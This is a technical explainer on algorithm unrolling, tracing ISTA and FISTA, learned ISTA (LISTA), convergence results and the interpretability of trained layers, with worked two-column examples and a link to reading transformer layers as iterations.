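# What unrolled algorithms and learned iterative solvers show about reading network layers as iterations

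## Sparse recovery, ISTA, and turning an algorithm into a network

Algorithm unrolling, or deep unfolding, turns an iterative algorithm into a neural network. An iterative algorithm repeats one update until its answer stops changing. A neural network passes its input through layers, each of which typically multiplies by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple non-linear function. To unroll an algorithm, an engineer writes a fixed number of its iterations as the layers of a network, then trains some or all of the numbers in those layers on examples. Gregor and LeCun introduced the technique in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding* (2010). Their trained network needed far fewer layers than the original algorithm needed iterations. Engineers have since unrolled algorithms for uses including medical imaging, image deblurring and speech separation.

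Unrolled networks are attractive for their interpretability as well as their speed. Monga, Li and Eldar (2019), in their survey *Algorithm Unrolling*, write that the trained network can be "naturally interpreted as a parameter optimized algorithm". Melnyk and Neumayer (2026), in their lecture notes *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems*, offer the same interpretation but note that once every layer has its own parameters, the network no longer optimises one fixed objective. One can measure how far the interpretation holds by comparing the network with its source algorithm, the hand-designed algorithm it is based on.

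That makes unrolled networks useful for studying a claim about transformers, the networks behind current language models. Researchers have proposed that transformers carry out gradient descent or some other named algorithm, with roughly one iteration per layer. This is harder to test because nobody built an algorithm into those layers, so researchers have to find it in the trained weights. Knowing how training changes an algorithm that was built in from the start helps them do that.

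### Sparse recovery and the Lasso

Most of the early work concerns sparse recovery, the problem of finding an unknown vector x* from m measurements b = Ax*, where the matrix A is known. The vector has n entries, nearly all of them zero, and m is usually smaller than n. In magnetic resonance imaging, for instance, fewer measurements mean a shorter scan, and most images have few large coefficients in a suitable basis, such as wavelets.

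With fewer equations than unknowns, infinitely many vectors fit b exactly, and sparsity has to pick out the right one. Trying every possible support (the set of positions where the vector is non-zero) is hopeless at realistic sizes: 20 non-zero entries among 500 allow more than 10³⁵ supports. The usual way round this is to charge for the size of the entries instead of counting them, which gives the Lasso:

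minimise F(x) = ½‖Ax − b‖² + λ‖x‖₁

Here ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of x, and λ sets how much the fit must improve to justify making an entry larger in absolute value. The problem is convex, so a descent algorithm cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is not global.

The name lasso comes from a statistics paper, Tibshirani's *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (1996). Tibshirani minimised the squared error subject to a cap on the sum of absolute values, which is the same problem with λ determined by the cap. He also used a picture to explain why some entries are exactly zero. In two dimensions, the cap confines the solution to a square standing on one corner, and the curves of equal squared error are ellipses. The solution is the first point where a growing ellipse touches the square. That point is often a corner, where one coordinate is zero.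 A cap on the sum of squares would give a circle, which has no corners. On data from prostate cancer patients with eight candidate predictors, Tibshirani's method kept three predictors and set the coefficients of the other five to zero.

We can test whether a vector x solves the Lasso by computing the inner product of each column of A with the residual b − Ax. Where the corresponding entry of x is non-zero, the product must equal λ times the sign of that entry. Where the entry is zero, the product must lie between −λ and λ.

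The Lasso solution is generally not x*, even with perfect measurements, because the penalty pulls every entry towards zero. A network could therefore learn to approximate either the minimiser of F or the true vector, and it matters a good deal which one it learns.

### One step of ISTA

The iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA) is the simplest standard method for the Lasso. Plain gradient descent is unsuitable because the absolute value is not differentiable at zero, so ISTA treats the two parts of F separately.

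The squared error has gradient Aᵀ(Ax − b). Let L be the largest eigenvalue of AᵀA, which bounds how fast that gradient can change. Then, for any current point x and any other point z,

½‖Az − b‖² ≤ ½‖Ax − b‖² + (z − x)ᵀAᵀ(Ax − b) + (L/2)‖z − x‖²

The right-hand side is a bowl that is never below the squared error and touches it at x. ISTA adds the penalty λ‖z‖₁ to the bowl and moves to the lowest point of the sum. The sum is never below F and equals F at x, so the move cannot increase F.

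Finding the lowest point is easy. Write v = x − (1/L)Aᵀ(Ax − b), the result of an ordinary gradient step. Completing the square turns the problem into minimising (L/2)‖z − v‖² + λ‖z‖₁, and here the entries no longer interact. Each zᵢ solves a problem in one variable. If vᵢ exceeds λ/L, the answer is vᵢ − λ/L; if vᵢ is below −λ/L, the answer is vᵢ + λ/L; anywhere in between, it is zero. This operation is soft-thresholding, S_θ, with threshold θ = λ/L. It moves every entry towards zero by θ and sets to zero any entry smaller than θ in size. The whole update is

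xₖ₊₁ = S_θ(xₖ − (1/L)Aᵀ(Axₖ − b)), with θ = λ/L

### Two steps by hand

This example uses a matrix A with columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), measurements b = (1, 0) and λ = 0.1. The true vector is x* = (1, 0), since b is the first column of A. With two measurements and two unknowns, x* could be found directly, but the small size keeps the arithmetic short. The columns have length one and inner product 0.6, so AᵀA has eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4. Hence L = 1.6 and θ = λ/L = 0.0625.

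Start from x₀ = (0, 0). The residual Ax₀ − b is (−1, 0) and the gradient is (−1, −0.6). Dividing by 1.6 and subtracting gives (0.625, 0.375), and soft-thresholding takes 0.0625 off each entry:

x₁ = (0.5625, 0.3125)

The second entry should be zero, but it has grown because the second column overlaps with the first and so also appears to explain part of b.

Now Ax₁ = (0.75, 0.25), the residual is (−0.25, 0.25), and the gradient is (−0.25, 0.05). The second component has changed sign, so the gradient step now lowers the second entry. It gives (0.71875, 0.28125), and after thresholding

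x₂ = (0.65625, 0.21875)

Carrying on, the second entry shrinks at every step and reaches exactly zero at the eighth.

| Vector | Entries | Lasso cost F |
|---|---|---|
| x₀ | (0, 0) | 0.5 |
| x₁ | (0.5625, 0.3125) | 0.15 |
| x₂ | (0.65625, 0.21875) | 0.1254 |
| x₈ | (0.8874, 0) | 0.0951 |
| Lasso solution | (0.9, 0) | 0.095 |
| True vector x* | (1, 0) | 0.1 |

The Lasso solution passes the test above. Its residual b − Ax is (0.1, 0), whose inner products with the two columns are 0.1, which equals λ, and 0.06, which is below λ. More generally, Ablin, Moreau and colleagues prove in *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* (2019) that when b equals one column of a matrix with distinct unit-length columns, the solution is 1 − λ at that position and zero elsewhere. The last two rows of the table show how the Lasso solution differs from the true vector. The true vector has a higher Lasso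 cost than (0.9, 0), so ISTA started at the true vector with this λ would move away from it. Replacing Aᵀ with a different matrix, with thresholds to match, changes where the iterates go, and training can exploit this.

### How fast ISTA converges

Beck and Teboulle (2009), in *A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems*, proved that after k steps from x₀ the cost satisfies

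F(xₖ) − F(x̂) ≤ L‖x₀ − x̂‖² / (2k)

where x̂ is a Lasso solution. Halving the guaranteed error takes twice as many steps. A 1/k rate like this is sublinear; linear convergence, where the error shrinks by at least a constant factor at each step, is much faster in the long run.

They also gave an accelerated version, FISTA, which does almost the same work per step. Instead of applying the ISTA update to the latest iterate, FISTA applies it to a point a little further along the line from the previous iterate to the latest one:

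yₖ₊₁ = xₖ + ((tₖ − 1)/tₖ₊₁)(xₖ − xₖ₋₁)

The numbers tₖ start at t₁ = 1 and follow tₖ₊₁ = (1 + √(1 + 4tₖ²))/2, so the extrapolation factor grows with each step. The bound improves to 2L‖x₀ − x̂‖²/(k + 1)². For the two-column example, the first bound guarantees an objective value within 0.0001 of the minimum after 6,480 steps of ISTA, and the second guarantees it after 160 steps of FISTA.

These are worst-case figures, and ISTA gets that close in eight steps here. The example is easy because A has a condition number (the ratio of its largest to its smallest singular value) of only 2. When the smallest eigenvalue μ of AᵀA is above zero, each step multiplies the gap in cost by at most 1 − μ/L, a linear rate that Ablin and colleagues quote as standard. With μ = 0.4 and L = 1.6, this factor is 0.75. In actual sparse recovery problems, A has fewer rows than columns, so μ is zero and the bound doesn't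 guarantee a linear rate until the iterates have settled on a small support.

FISTA is much faster than ISTA on harder problems. Beck and Teboulle deblurred a 256 × 256 photograph and found that ISTA had a higher objective value after 1,000 iterations than FISTA had after 100. On a smaller noiseless test image, with the penalty switched off, FISTA took 275 iterations to match ISTA's result after 10,000. Anyone who trains a faster version of ISTA should therefore compare it with FISTA as well, since much of the possible speedup requires no training.

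### The same step as a network layer

Multiply out the ISTA update and collect the terms in b and in xₖ:

xₖ₊₁ = S_θ(W₁b + W₂xₖ)

with W₁ = (1/L)Aᵀ, W₂ = I − (1/L)AᵀA and θ = λ/L. This is a neural network layer: two matrix multiplications, a sum, and a fixed non-linear function of each entry. Soft-thresholding is even a close relative of the most common such function, the rectified linear unit or ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero. One can write S_θ(v) as ReLU(v − θ) − ReLU(−v − θ).

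A network of K such layers, with b fed into each layer and zero as the starting point, computes K iterations of ISTA exactly. In the example, W₁ has rows (0.625, 0) and (0.375, 0.5), and W₂ has rows (0.375, −0.375) and (−0.375, 0.375). When the layer is applied to x₁, W₁b = (0.625, 0.375) and W₂x₁ = (0.09375, −0.09375). Thresholding their sum, (0.71875, 0.28125), gives the same x₂ as before.

W₁ compares the measurements with each column of A. The off-diagonal entries of W₂ are negative here because the columns overlap, so a large first entry in the current estimate lowers the second entry in the next. Gregor and LeCun call W₂ a mutual inhibition matrix and stress that a single layer without it cannot make two similar columns compete to represent the same input.

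Unlike a textbook feed-forward network, this network receives the measurements at every layer, not only the first. Its layers also share the same weights, which makes it a recurrent network run for a fixed number of steps. Many later versions instead give each layer its own matrices and threshold.

Training then starts from these weights, or from others, and adjusts them. ISTA with a given A has only two free parameters, the penalty and the step size. The layer in the two-dimensional example has nine, four in each matrix plus the threshold. Most settings of those nine don't correspond to any ISTA step for this A. A trained network can therefore keep the shape of the layer but compute something other than a gradient step followed by a threshold.

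### Transformers and repeated addition

A transformer works on a sequence, such as the words of a prompt, and keeps one vector for each position. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. If hₖ stands for all the vectors together after k layers, then

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + uₖ(hₖ)

The update uₖ has two parts. Attention moves information between positions by giving each position a weighted sum of vectors computed from the others, with weights that depend on how well the two positions match. A small feed-forward network then processes each position separately.

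Gradient descent has the same form, with the update −(1/L)Aᵀ(Axₖ − b). This resemblance encourages people to read layers as iterations, but it is very weak evidence on its own, because any sequence of vectors fits the formula if each update is defined as the difference between one vector and the next. The layers of a standard transformer also have different weights, so even if each layer applies a familiar kind of update, the architecture does not require any two layers to apply the same one.

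The case for reading layers as iterations comes mostly from in-context learning, where a model solves a new task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Sparse recovery fits this format well. The prompt contains the rows of A, each with its measurement, followed by a new row whose measurement the model has to predict. To predict it well, the model has to compute something equivalent to x* while it processes the prompt, using only a fixed number of layers.

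Theorists often study a simplified model that uses linear attention. Ordinary attention measures the match between two positions by the inner product of two vectors, a query and a key, then uses the softmax function to turn the matches into positive weights that sum to one. Linear attention omits the softmax and uses the inner products directly. Without feed-forward parts, each layer is then a polynomial in its input and can be analysed with algebra. Linear attention also suits the problem because the gradient of a squared error is a sum over measurements, each contributing its row of A times its residual, and linear attention computes sums of products of this kind.

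### Three claims about a network and an algorithm

"The network runs ISTA" can mean that the network produces ISTA's outputs, that it passes through ISTA's intermediate states, or that its layers apply ISTA's update rule. People often confuse these meanings, perhaps because the unrolled network with the weights above satisfies all three.

Matching outputs are weak evidence that two methods take the same steps. Coordinate descent, another standard method for the Lasso, changes one entry at a time, choosing the entry that would move most. In the two-column example, it sets the first entry to 0.9, finds that the second should stay at zero, and finishes after that one change. ISTA approaches the same (0.9, 0) through (0.5625, 0.3125) and other vectors that coordinate descent never visits. The training loss usually doesn't measure this difference. Gregor and LeCun trained their ISTA-shaped network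 only on the squared error of its last layer, using target vectors computed by coordinate descent.

Matching intermediate states is stronger evidence, but it can still fail to show which update rule the network uses. FISTA begins with t₁ = 1, which makes its first extrapolation zero, so from the same start ISTA and FISTA produce identical x₁ and x₂ and differ only from the third step. A two-layer network that outputs (0.5625, 0.3125) and then (0.65625, 0.21875) exactly matches both algorithms. Transformers are harder to test because their vectors have many more entries than x, and those entries are unlabeled. A researcher has to choose how to extract an estimate of x from them, and a flexible enough method may find the expected sequence whether or not the layers use it.

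The claim about the update rule covers states the network would not normally reach. If a layer applies ISTA's rule, it sends any vector x, with any measurements b, to the vector ISTA would produce next. The network and ISTA therefore have the same states and outputs at equal depth when they start from the same point. But a network can match ISTA's outputs without matching its states, or match its states from the usual start without applying its rule. Testing the rule therefore requires intervening on the network, by starting it from an unusual state, running the layer more times than in training, or replacing the layer with an explicit formula for its update. Gregor and LeCun said that nothing guarantees a trained network will converge to the correct sparse vector when run for more steps than it was trained for, whereas ISTA converges from any start. They also expected good answers only on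 inputs like those in the training set.

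## The first learned ISTA network and its speed-up

Gregor and LeCun wanted to make sparse coding fast enough for real-time image recognition. In sparse coding, b is a small patch of an image and the columns of A are simple patterns, such as short edges at various angles. The vector x, called the code, gives the amount of each pattern used to rebuild the patch, and an image classifier takes the codes as input. Every patch poses a new Lasso problem with the same A, and an image has many patches, so solving each problem to convergence takes too long.

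### Training the layers

Their network, learned ISTA or LISTA, uses the layer S_θ(W₁b + W₂xₖ) but trains W₁, W₂ and θ instead of computing them from A. Each entry of x has its own threshold, so θ is now a vector. The layers share these parameters, so adding layers doesn't add parameters. For a 100-pixel patch and a 400-entry code, W₁ has 40,000 numbers, W₂ has 160,000 and θ has 400.

The loss for each training patch was half the squared distance between the network's output and the Lasso solution, which Gregor and LeCun computed by coordinate descent. Backpropagation computes the gradient of this loss by working backwards from the output. At each layer it drops the error for entries that soft-thresholding set to zero, then multiplies the rest by the transpose of W₂ to get the error for the layer before. The layers share W₂, so their contributions to its gradient are added together. The Lasso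 cost F affects these updates only through the target codes, so no term in the loss rewards an individual layer for lowering F.

They also tested whether soft-thresholding, the non-linear function in ISTA, was the right choice. In a one-layer network, they replaced it with an adjustable curve and trained the curve's shape. Although soft-thresholding was not built in, the trained curve came very close to it, with slightly rounded corners. The new curve lowered the error only a little, so they kept soft-thresholding.

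### Results on image patches

Gregor and LeCun took 10 × 10 patches of photographs and adjusted them to have the same mean and variance. They set λ to 0.5, learned A from patches of the same kind, and then kept A fixed. The table gives the squared distance between each method's code and the Lasso solution, for codes with 100 and 400 entries.

| Method | Error, 100 entries | Error, 400 entries |
|---|---|---|
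| One trained layer with a tanh curve | 8.6 | 10.7 |
| One trained layer with soft-thresholding | 3.29 | 4.82 |
| One iteration of LISTA | 1.50 | 2.45 |
| Three iterations of LISTA | 0.98 | 2.12 |
| Seven iterations of LISTA | 0.52 | 1.62 |
| One iteration of FISTA | 21 | 22 |

FISTA needed 18 iterations to match one iteration of LISTA with 100 entries, and 35 iterations with 400 entries. Gregor and LeCun put the speed-up at roughly 20 times for approximate solutions.

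The saving in computation is smaller than the saving in iterations. LISTA starts from S_θ(W₁b) instead of zero, so its "one iteration" already applies soft-thresholding twice. Multiplying by W₂ also takes a lot of computation when the code is long. With 400 entries it takes 160,000 multiplications, whereas FISTA can apply A and then Aᵀ with 80,000. If neither method skips zero entries, 35 iterations of FISTA take about 14 times as many multiplications as one of LISTA.

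Most of LISTA's gain comes at the start. Going from one iteration to seven cuts its error by about two-thirds with 100 entries but by only a third with 400. FISTA's error keeps falling towards zero the longer it runs, so LISTA is mainly useful for getting a rough answer quickly.

To reduce LISTA's computation, Gregor and LeCun kept most entries of W₂ at zero during training, choosing those that were smallest in the matrix FISTA uses. Removing about 80% of the entries raised the error from about 1.6 to about 2.0, still well below that of a single trained layer. They concluded that a small amount of inhibition between code entries is enough if it suits the data. ISTA's W₂ contains the inner product of every pair of columns of A, and all of them are needed to compute the gradient of the squared error. With most of them missing, the LISTA layer no longer takes a gradient step on the original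 problem, but it still produces useful codes.

### Why so few layers are enough

Gregor and LeCun explained that LISTA is faster because it only has to work for inputs like those it was trained on, whereas ISTA has to work for any input b.

For example, suppose every input in the previous section's two-column problem is a multiple of one column of A, either (1, 0) or (0.6, 0.8). Set W₁ to the inverse of A, which has rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), set W₂ to zero, and set both thresholds to 0.1. For b = (1, 0), W₁b is (1, 0), and thresholding gives (0.9, 0). This is the exact Lasso solution, which ISTA was still approaching after eight steps. The same layer is exact for every multiple of either column. ISTA can't have these weights at any step size, because its W₁ is always a multiple of Aᵀ.

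If b is the sum of the two columns, (1.6, 0.8), the layer outputs (0.9, 0.9), but the Lasso solution is (0.9375, 0.9375). ISTA would converge to that solution, but adding layers to the network doesn't help, because W₂ is zero and every layer gives the same output. In real sparse coding problems A usually has no inverse, so a trained network can't be exact in this way, but it can still give up accuracy on some inputs to be faster on others.

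In *Some Intriguing Observations on the Learnt Matrices in Deep Unfolded Networks*, Nareddy, Perumal and Seelamantula (2025) trained a 15-layer LISTA to recover vectors with 100 entries from 70 noisy measurements. It needed about 100,000 training examples to outperform ISTA. In a separate comparison, ISTA was more accurate at every noise level they tried. At the noise level they used for training, LISTA's squared error was roughly six times ISTA's. When they removed almost all the noise, ISTA became much more accurate, but LISTA's accuracy hardly changed. They don't report how many iterations ISTA ran in either comparison, which probably matters a lot.

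### Learned coordinate descent

Gregor and LeCun also unrolled coordinate descent. The classical method keeps a vector v, which starts as Aᵀb, and applies soft-thresholding to it to find the code entry that would change most. It updates that entry, then adds a multiple of one column of I − AᵀA to v. Each step takes about as many operations as the code has entries, far fewer than a full multiplication by W₂. The learned version chooses entries by the same rule but trains the two matrices and the thresholds.

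Five learned steps matched 100 classical ones. In their abstract, Gregor and LeCun report a tenfold saving in total computation. They also used the codes to classify handwritten digits. With codes for whole images, the error rate was 2.32% after ten learned steps, 5.24% after ten classical steps, and 2.15% with exact Lasso solutions. With codes for 25 overlapping patches per image, it was 1.42% after ten learned steps and 1.33% with exact solutions, a difference they consider insignificant. The learned steps took about one-eighteenth of the time.

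The advantage disappeared in long runs, where learned coordinate descent trained from random weights did worse than the classical method. Starting from the classical weights improved the long runs significantly but seemed to make the short runs worse. This suggests that good weights for a short run are some way from the classical ones. Nareddy and colleagues similarly found that, over 25 random starts, training LISTA from random weights began with a higher error but converged faster than training it from ISTA's weights.

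### What later networks let training change

Shlezinger, Segarra and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Unfolding*, survey the networks that followed and sort them by what training can change.

Some networks train only the solver's settings. For ISTA, this can mean replacing the step size 1/L with a trained value in each layer, both in the gradient step and in the threshold. Whatever the trained values are, each layer still takes a gradient step on the original squared error and then applies a threshold. The network can depart from ISTA only by taking steps too long to guarantee that F falls. The formula also still contains A, so an engineer can change A without retraining. Shlezinger and colleagues call such networks fully interpretable.

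Other networks also train the parameters of the objective. A layer might replace A with a trained matrix H and λ with a trained penalty, so that it takes an ISTA step on its own Lasso problem. The next layer may take a step on a different problem. Each layer is recognisable as an ISTA step, but the sequence need not lower any single objective. Shlezinger and colleagues put LISTA in this group and describe its interpretability as "structural here rather than global".

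That description slightly overstates how closely LISTA follows ISTA. If a layer took an ISTA step of size α for some matrix H, then W₁ would be αHᵀ and W₂ would be I − W₁W₁ᵀ/α. So W₂ would be symmetric, and W₁ and α would determine it. LISTA trains W₂ separately without enforcing this relation, although later theorems do relate the two matrices in a special case.

A third approach keeps the source algorithm's update T and adds a correction from a small neural network:

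xₖ₊₁ = T(xₖ) + Δₖ(xₖ, b)

Shlezinger and colleagues regard the correction as a small adjustment that largely preserves the algorithm's meaning. But the formula doesn't limit the size of Δₖ, and a flexible enough correction could cancel T and replace it with a completely different update. Their interpretation therefore depends on how large the trained corrections are.

Replacing the whole update with a neural network gives the most freedom. DeepSIC, a receiver that separates signals sent by several users at once, does this. The classical algorithm estimates each user's signal, subtracts the estimated interference from the others, and repeats. DeepSIC passes the same estimates from layer to layer, but trained networks do the rest of the calculation, so it can work on channels that violate the classical algorithm's assumptions. The main thing it keeps from that algorithm is the pattern of which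 estimates feed into which.

Each of these networks can also share parameters between layers or train separate ones. Using separate parameters changes the source algorithm substantially, although Monga and colleagues call it a "slight departure". With 400-entry codes, seven separate LISTA layers have 1.4 million parameters, compared with 200,400 if the layers share them. An engineer can repeat a shared layer indefinitely to see whether it converges, but with separate layers there is no obvious next iteration after the last one.

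Training more parameters does not always make a network faster. Shlezinger and colleagues built a ten-layer network of each of the four kinds for robust principal component analysis, which splits a matrix into a sparse part and a low-rank part. The network that trained only solver settings had 30 parameters, the one with corrections had about 3 million, and the one with neural networks in place of part of the update had about 10 million. Given a correct description of the problem, all four reached about the same error in ten layers, so 30 parameters were enough for the speed-up in this test. The source algorithm took more than 100,000 iterations to converge, but its settings were tuned for the final result rather than a short run, which makes the networks' advantage look larger. When the description contained errors, departing from the original objective helped, and the network with trained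 objective parameters did clearly best, ahead of the 10-million-parameter network.

### Do trained networks inherit interpretability?

In their survey, Monga and colleagues write that the layers of an unrolled network "naturally inherit interpretability from the iteration procedure". They argue for this mainly from how the networks are built. Their table comparing unrolled networks with the alternatives covers running time and parameter counts, neither of which measures interpretability. Yet *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a book on building networks from optimisation algorithms, credits the survey with demonstrating that unrolled networks are more interpretable than generic ones.

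Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, distinguish generic interpretations, which apply to every network with a given architecture whatever its weights, from specific ones, which explain what one set of trained weights computes. "Each layer performs a step of sparse coding" is generic because it applies equally to a LISTA network before and after training, so it can't explain what training changed. Zhang and colleagues call the loss of a specific interpretation during ordinary training the algorithmic alignment gap.

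The trained weights of LISTA show such a gap. ISTA's W₂ has large positive diagonal entries, which carry most of the current estimate forward. Nareddy and colleagues found that the trained W₂ has negative diagonal entries and some singular values above 1. If W₂ had the form I − αHᵀH, singular values above 1 would mean a step size at which plain gradient descent on the squared error diverges. So either the layer takes a step that would be unstable without the threshold, or it doesn't take a gradient step on any squared error.

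They tested this by running the trained matrices for up to 1,000 layers. The size of the output stayed nearly constant with soft-thresholding but grew exponentially without it. In ISTA, the gradient step is stable even without the threshold, which is there to make the answer sparse. In this network, the threshold is also needed to keep the output from growing exponentially. The test measured only the size of the output, so it doesn't show that the answer stayed accurate over the extra layers.

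A weaker version of the claim is that the vectors passed between layers are estimates of the answer that improve gradually. Shlezinger, Eldar and Boyd (2022) argue this in *Model-Based Deep Learning*, adding that features inside a generic network rarely have a clear meaning. It is reasonable to expect gradual improvement if the loss covers every layer, but many networks are trained with a loss on only the last one. In *The Geometry of LISTA*, van Gorp, Nolan and colleagues (2025) trained ten-layer networks this way, starting from ISTA's weights. The error stayed high in the middle layers and fell sharply only near the end. The final answers were still good, and ISTA needed up to 1,024 iterations and about 75 times as long to match them.

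Van Gorp and colleagues also trained the same architecture with two different losses. Both ISTA and LISTA are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of possible measurements b divides into regions, and within each region the output is a linear function of b plus a constant. On a two-dimensional slice of that space, training on squared error produced many small regions, while training on absolute error produced fewer, larger ones around the data. Both networks had the same source algorithm and starting weights, so neither can explain the difference.

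How much of an unrolled network can be interpreted also depends on which algorithm the engineer unrolls. *Graph Structure Learning with Interpretable Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) compares two networks that infer the links of a graph from data. One unrolls primal-dual splitting, and none of its parameters has a clear meaning on its own. The other unrolls a dual proximal gradient method for the same problem. It has a parameter with a clear meaning on its own, and a third fewer parameters in total.

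The source algorithm can be valuable as a design even if the trained network no longer follows it. *Learned iterative networks* (2025) gives the example of reconstructing a 512 × 512 image in X-ray tomography. A generic network with fully connected layers would need about 85 billion parameters in its first two layers alone. A network based on an iterative algorithm needs about 100,000 and works well after training on data from around 200 patients. Much of this saving comes from building the scanner's known physics into the layers, and this can be done without each trained layer being an optimisation step.

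To preserve a specific interpretation, Zhang and colleagues propose limiting how far training can move the weights. They start from a network that exactly computes a known set of image statistics, then train it to classify textures while controlling how far the weights move in total from their starting values. They prove that, under a stability condition, their bound on the gap between training and test error grows in proportion to the distance allowed. The bound is a reason to expect good performance on new data, but it doesn't guarantee that the network still runs the original algorithm. They say only that the network "roughly retains" its original interpretation.

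In iterative networks, the distance between two sets of weights can be a poor guide to how differently the networks behave. Suppose a layer multiplies some component of x by 0.99, and training changes this to 1.01. Without thresholding, the total factor changes from 0.86 to 1.16 over 15 layers, and from 0.00004 to about 21,000 over 1,000 layers.

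## Learned ISTA trained to recover the true signal

Gregor and LeCun trained LISTA to reproduce Lasso solutions because an image patch has no true code. In sparse recovery, the measurements come from a true vector x*. Anyone who knows A can make any amount of training data by drawing random sparse vectors and multiplying them by A. The loss can then be the squared distance between the network's output and x*. To do well on this loss, a network must do something other than solve the Lasso problem.

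Nagahisa, Hayakawa and Iiguni (2025), in *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery*, measured the effect of changing only the training target. They unrolled 120 steps of ISTA for 210 × 300 matrices and trained only the step sizes. A network trained to lower the Lasso cost reached nearly the same answer as ISTA in fewer steps. A network trained to recover the true signal x* ended closer to x* than ISTA did, but did not minimise the Lasso cost. Each of its layers was still an ISTA step, and an ISTA step of any size leaves the Lasso solution unchanged, so the network could only give a different answer by stopping before it reached that solution. The trained step sizes were large for about 20 layers and small after that, which would make the network stop early in this way.

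Because LISTA also trains its matrices and thresholds, it can change the point where the layers come to rest.

### The weights that convergence to x* requires

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds*, worked out what the weights must look like if the layers converge to x*. They gave every layer its own W₁, W₂ and θ and considered a network of unlimited depth that starts from zero. Suppose that, without noise, its layers converge to x* for every vector with at most s non-zero entries of limited size, where s is at least 2. Suppose also that the matrices W₂ stay bounded and that the convergence is uniform, meaning that a single depth gives the required accuracy for all these vectors. Theorem 1 states that, as the depth k grows,

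W₂ − (I − W₁A) → 0 and θ → 0

The proof looks at a layer so deep that its input and output are both close to x*. Wherever x* is non-zero, soft-thresholding subtracts θ times the sign of the entry. Since b = Ax*, the layer's formula gives, on the support of x*,

(W₂ + W₁A − I)x* ≈ θ sign(x*)

If we replace x* with 2x*, which is also allowed when the entries of x* are small enough, the left side doubles and the right side stays the same. Both versions can hold only if θ is close to zero, so the left side must also be close to zero for every allowed x*. Vectors x* with two nonzero entries are enough to show this for every entry of the matrix in brackets, so the whole matrix must tend to zero.

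Chen and colleagues call this relation partial weight coupling and propose imposing it on every layer. Writing Wᵀ for W₁, the layer becomes

xₖ₊₁ = S_θ(xₖ + Wᵀ(b − Axₖ))

ISTA has the same formula with (1/L)Aᵀ in place of Wᵀ. Like ISTA, the coupled layer computes the residual b − Axₖ from the true A, multiplies it by a matrix, adds the result to the current estimate and thresholds the sum. At x* the residual is zero, so the layer moves x* only by the threshold θ. This threshold goes to zero with depth, whereas ISTA's stays fixed.

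However, the coupled layer doesn't necessarily take a gradient step. The correction Wᵀ(Ax − b) is the gradient of some function only if WᵀA is symmetric, and Theorem 1 doesn't require that. The theorem also applies only in the limit of infinite depth, so a network with 16 layers could violate the coupling in every layer and still give good answers.

### How to choose W

In the two-column example, where A has columns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), let Wᵀ again be the inverse of A, so that W has columns (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). For b = (1, 0), a layer that starts from zero computes Wᵀb = (1, 0) and then applies the threshold. A threshold of zero gives exactly x*, whereas the earlier threshold of 0.1 gave the Lasso solution. In this example, the same matrix works for both targets, and only the threshold differs.

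One step is enough because WᵀA is the identity. That is impossible when A has more columns than rows: WᵀA then has n rows and n columns but rank at most m, whereas the identity has rank n. To see what the leftover entries do, write aᵢ and wᵢ for the columns of A and W, and e for the current error xₖ − x*. Without noise, entry i of the layer before thresholding is

x*ᵢ + (1 − wᵢᵀaᵢ)eᵢ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (wᵢᵀaⱼ)eⱼ

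If wᵢᵀaᵢ = 1, the entry's own error cancels, leaving only leakage from errors in the other entries. The off-diagonal entries of WᵀA control this leakage, so WᵀA should have ones on its diagonal and small entries elsewhere.

When W = A, the largest off-diagonal entry in absolute value is the mutual coherence of A, μ, a standard measure of how much the columns overlap. Chen and colleagues define a generalised mutual coherence, μ̃, as the smallest value this maximum can take over all W that keep ones on the diagonal. If the columns of A have length one, W = A meets that condition, so μ̃ is never larger than μ.

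Their Theorem 2 states that, for sparse enough signals, there are weights and thresholds that make the coupled network converge linearly to x*. The proof uses a W that achieves μ̃, and sets each layer's threshold to μ̃ times the largest total absolute error that any allowed signal can have at that depth. Off the support, the leakage is never larger than the threshold, so the layer outputs zero there. On the support, each entry's new error is at most the leakage plus the threshold. Adding these up over s entries shows that each layer multiplies the worst-case total error by at most μ̃(2s − 1). This factor is below 1 when

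s < (1 + 1/μ̃)/2

With noise, the same argument leaves a final error proportional to the noise level.

A third column, (0, 1), turns the example into one with more unknowns than measurements. The matrix W with columns (1, −1/3), (5/7, 5/7) and (−1/2, 1) has μ̃ = 5/7, or about 0.714; W = A would give 0.8. Suppose the true vector has one non-zero entry, no larger than 1. For b = (1, 0) and x* = (1, 0, 0), the first three layers compute:

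| Layer | Before thresholding | Threshold | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.714, −0.5) | 0.714 | (0.286, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0.510, −0.357) | 0.510 | (0.490, 0, 0) |
| 3 | (1, 0.364, −0.255) | 0.364 | (0.636, 0, 0) |

The error shrinks by a factor of 5/7 at each layer, and the threshold shrinks with it. ISTA with a fixed λ would converge to (1 − λ, 0, 0) instead.

In every row, the first entry is already correct before thresholding, which then shrinks it. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues introduced support selection, which exempts a small percentage of the entries from thresholding. It picks the largest entries because they probably belong to the support. Exempting one entry in the example gives (1, 0, 0) after the first layer. Chen and colleagues proved that support selection never worsens the bound and improves it if the signal is large enough compared with the noise. They designed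 this change to soft-thresholding themselves and set the percentage by hand.

### How much the theorem explains

Little of the linear rate's advantage over ISTA's sublinear rate depends on finding a special W. The proof uses only the ones on the diagonal and the size of the other entries. W = A meets the same conditions, with μ in place of μ̃, so an untrained method that uses Aᵀ and lowers its thresholds at the right rate also converges linearly to x* if x* is sparse enough. A better W gives a faster rate and allows x* to have more non-zero entries.

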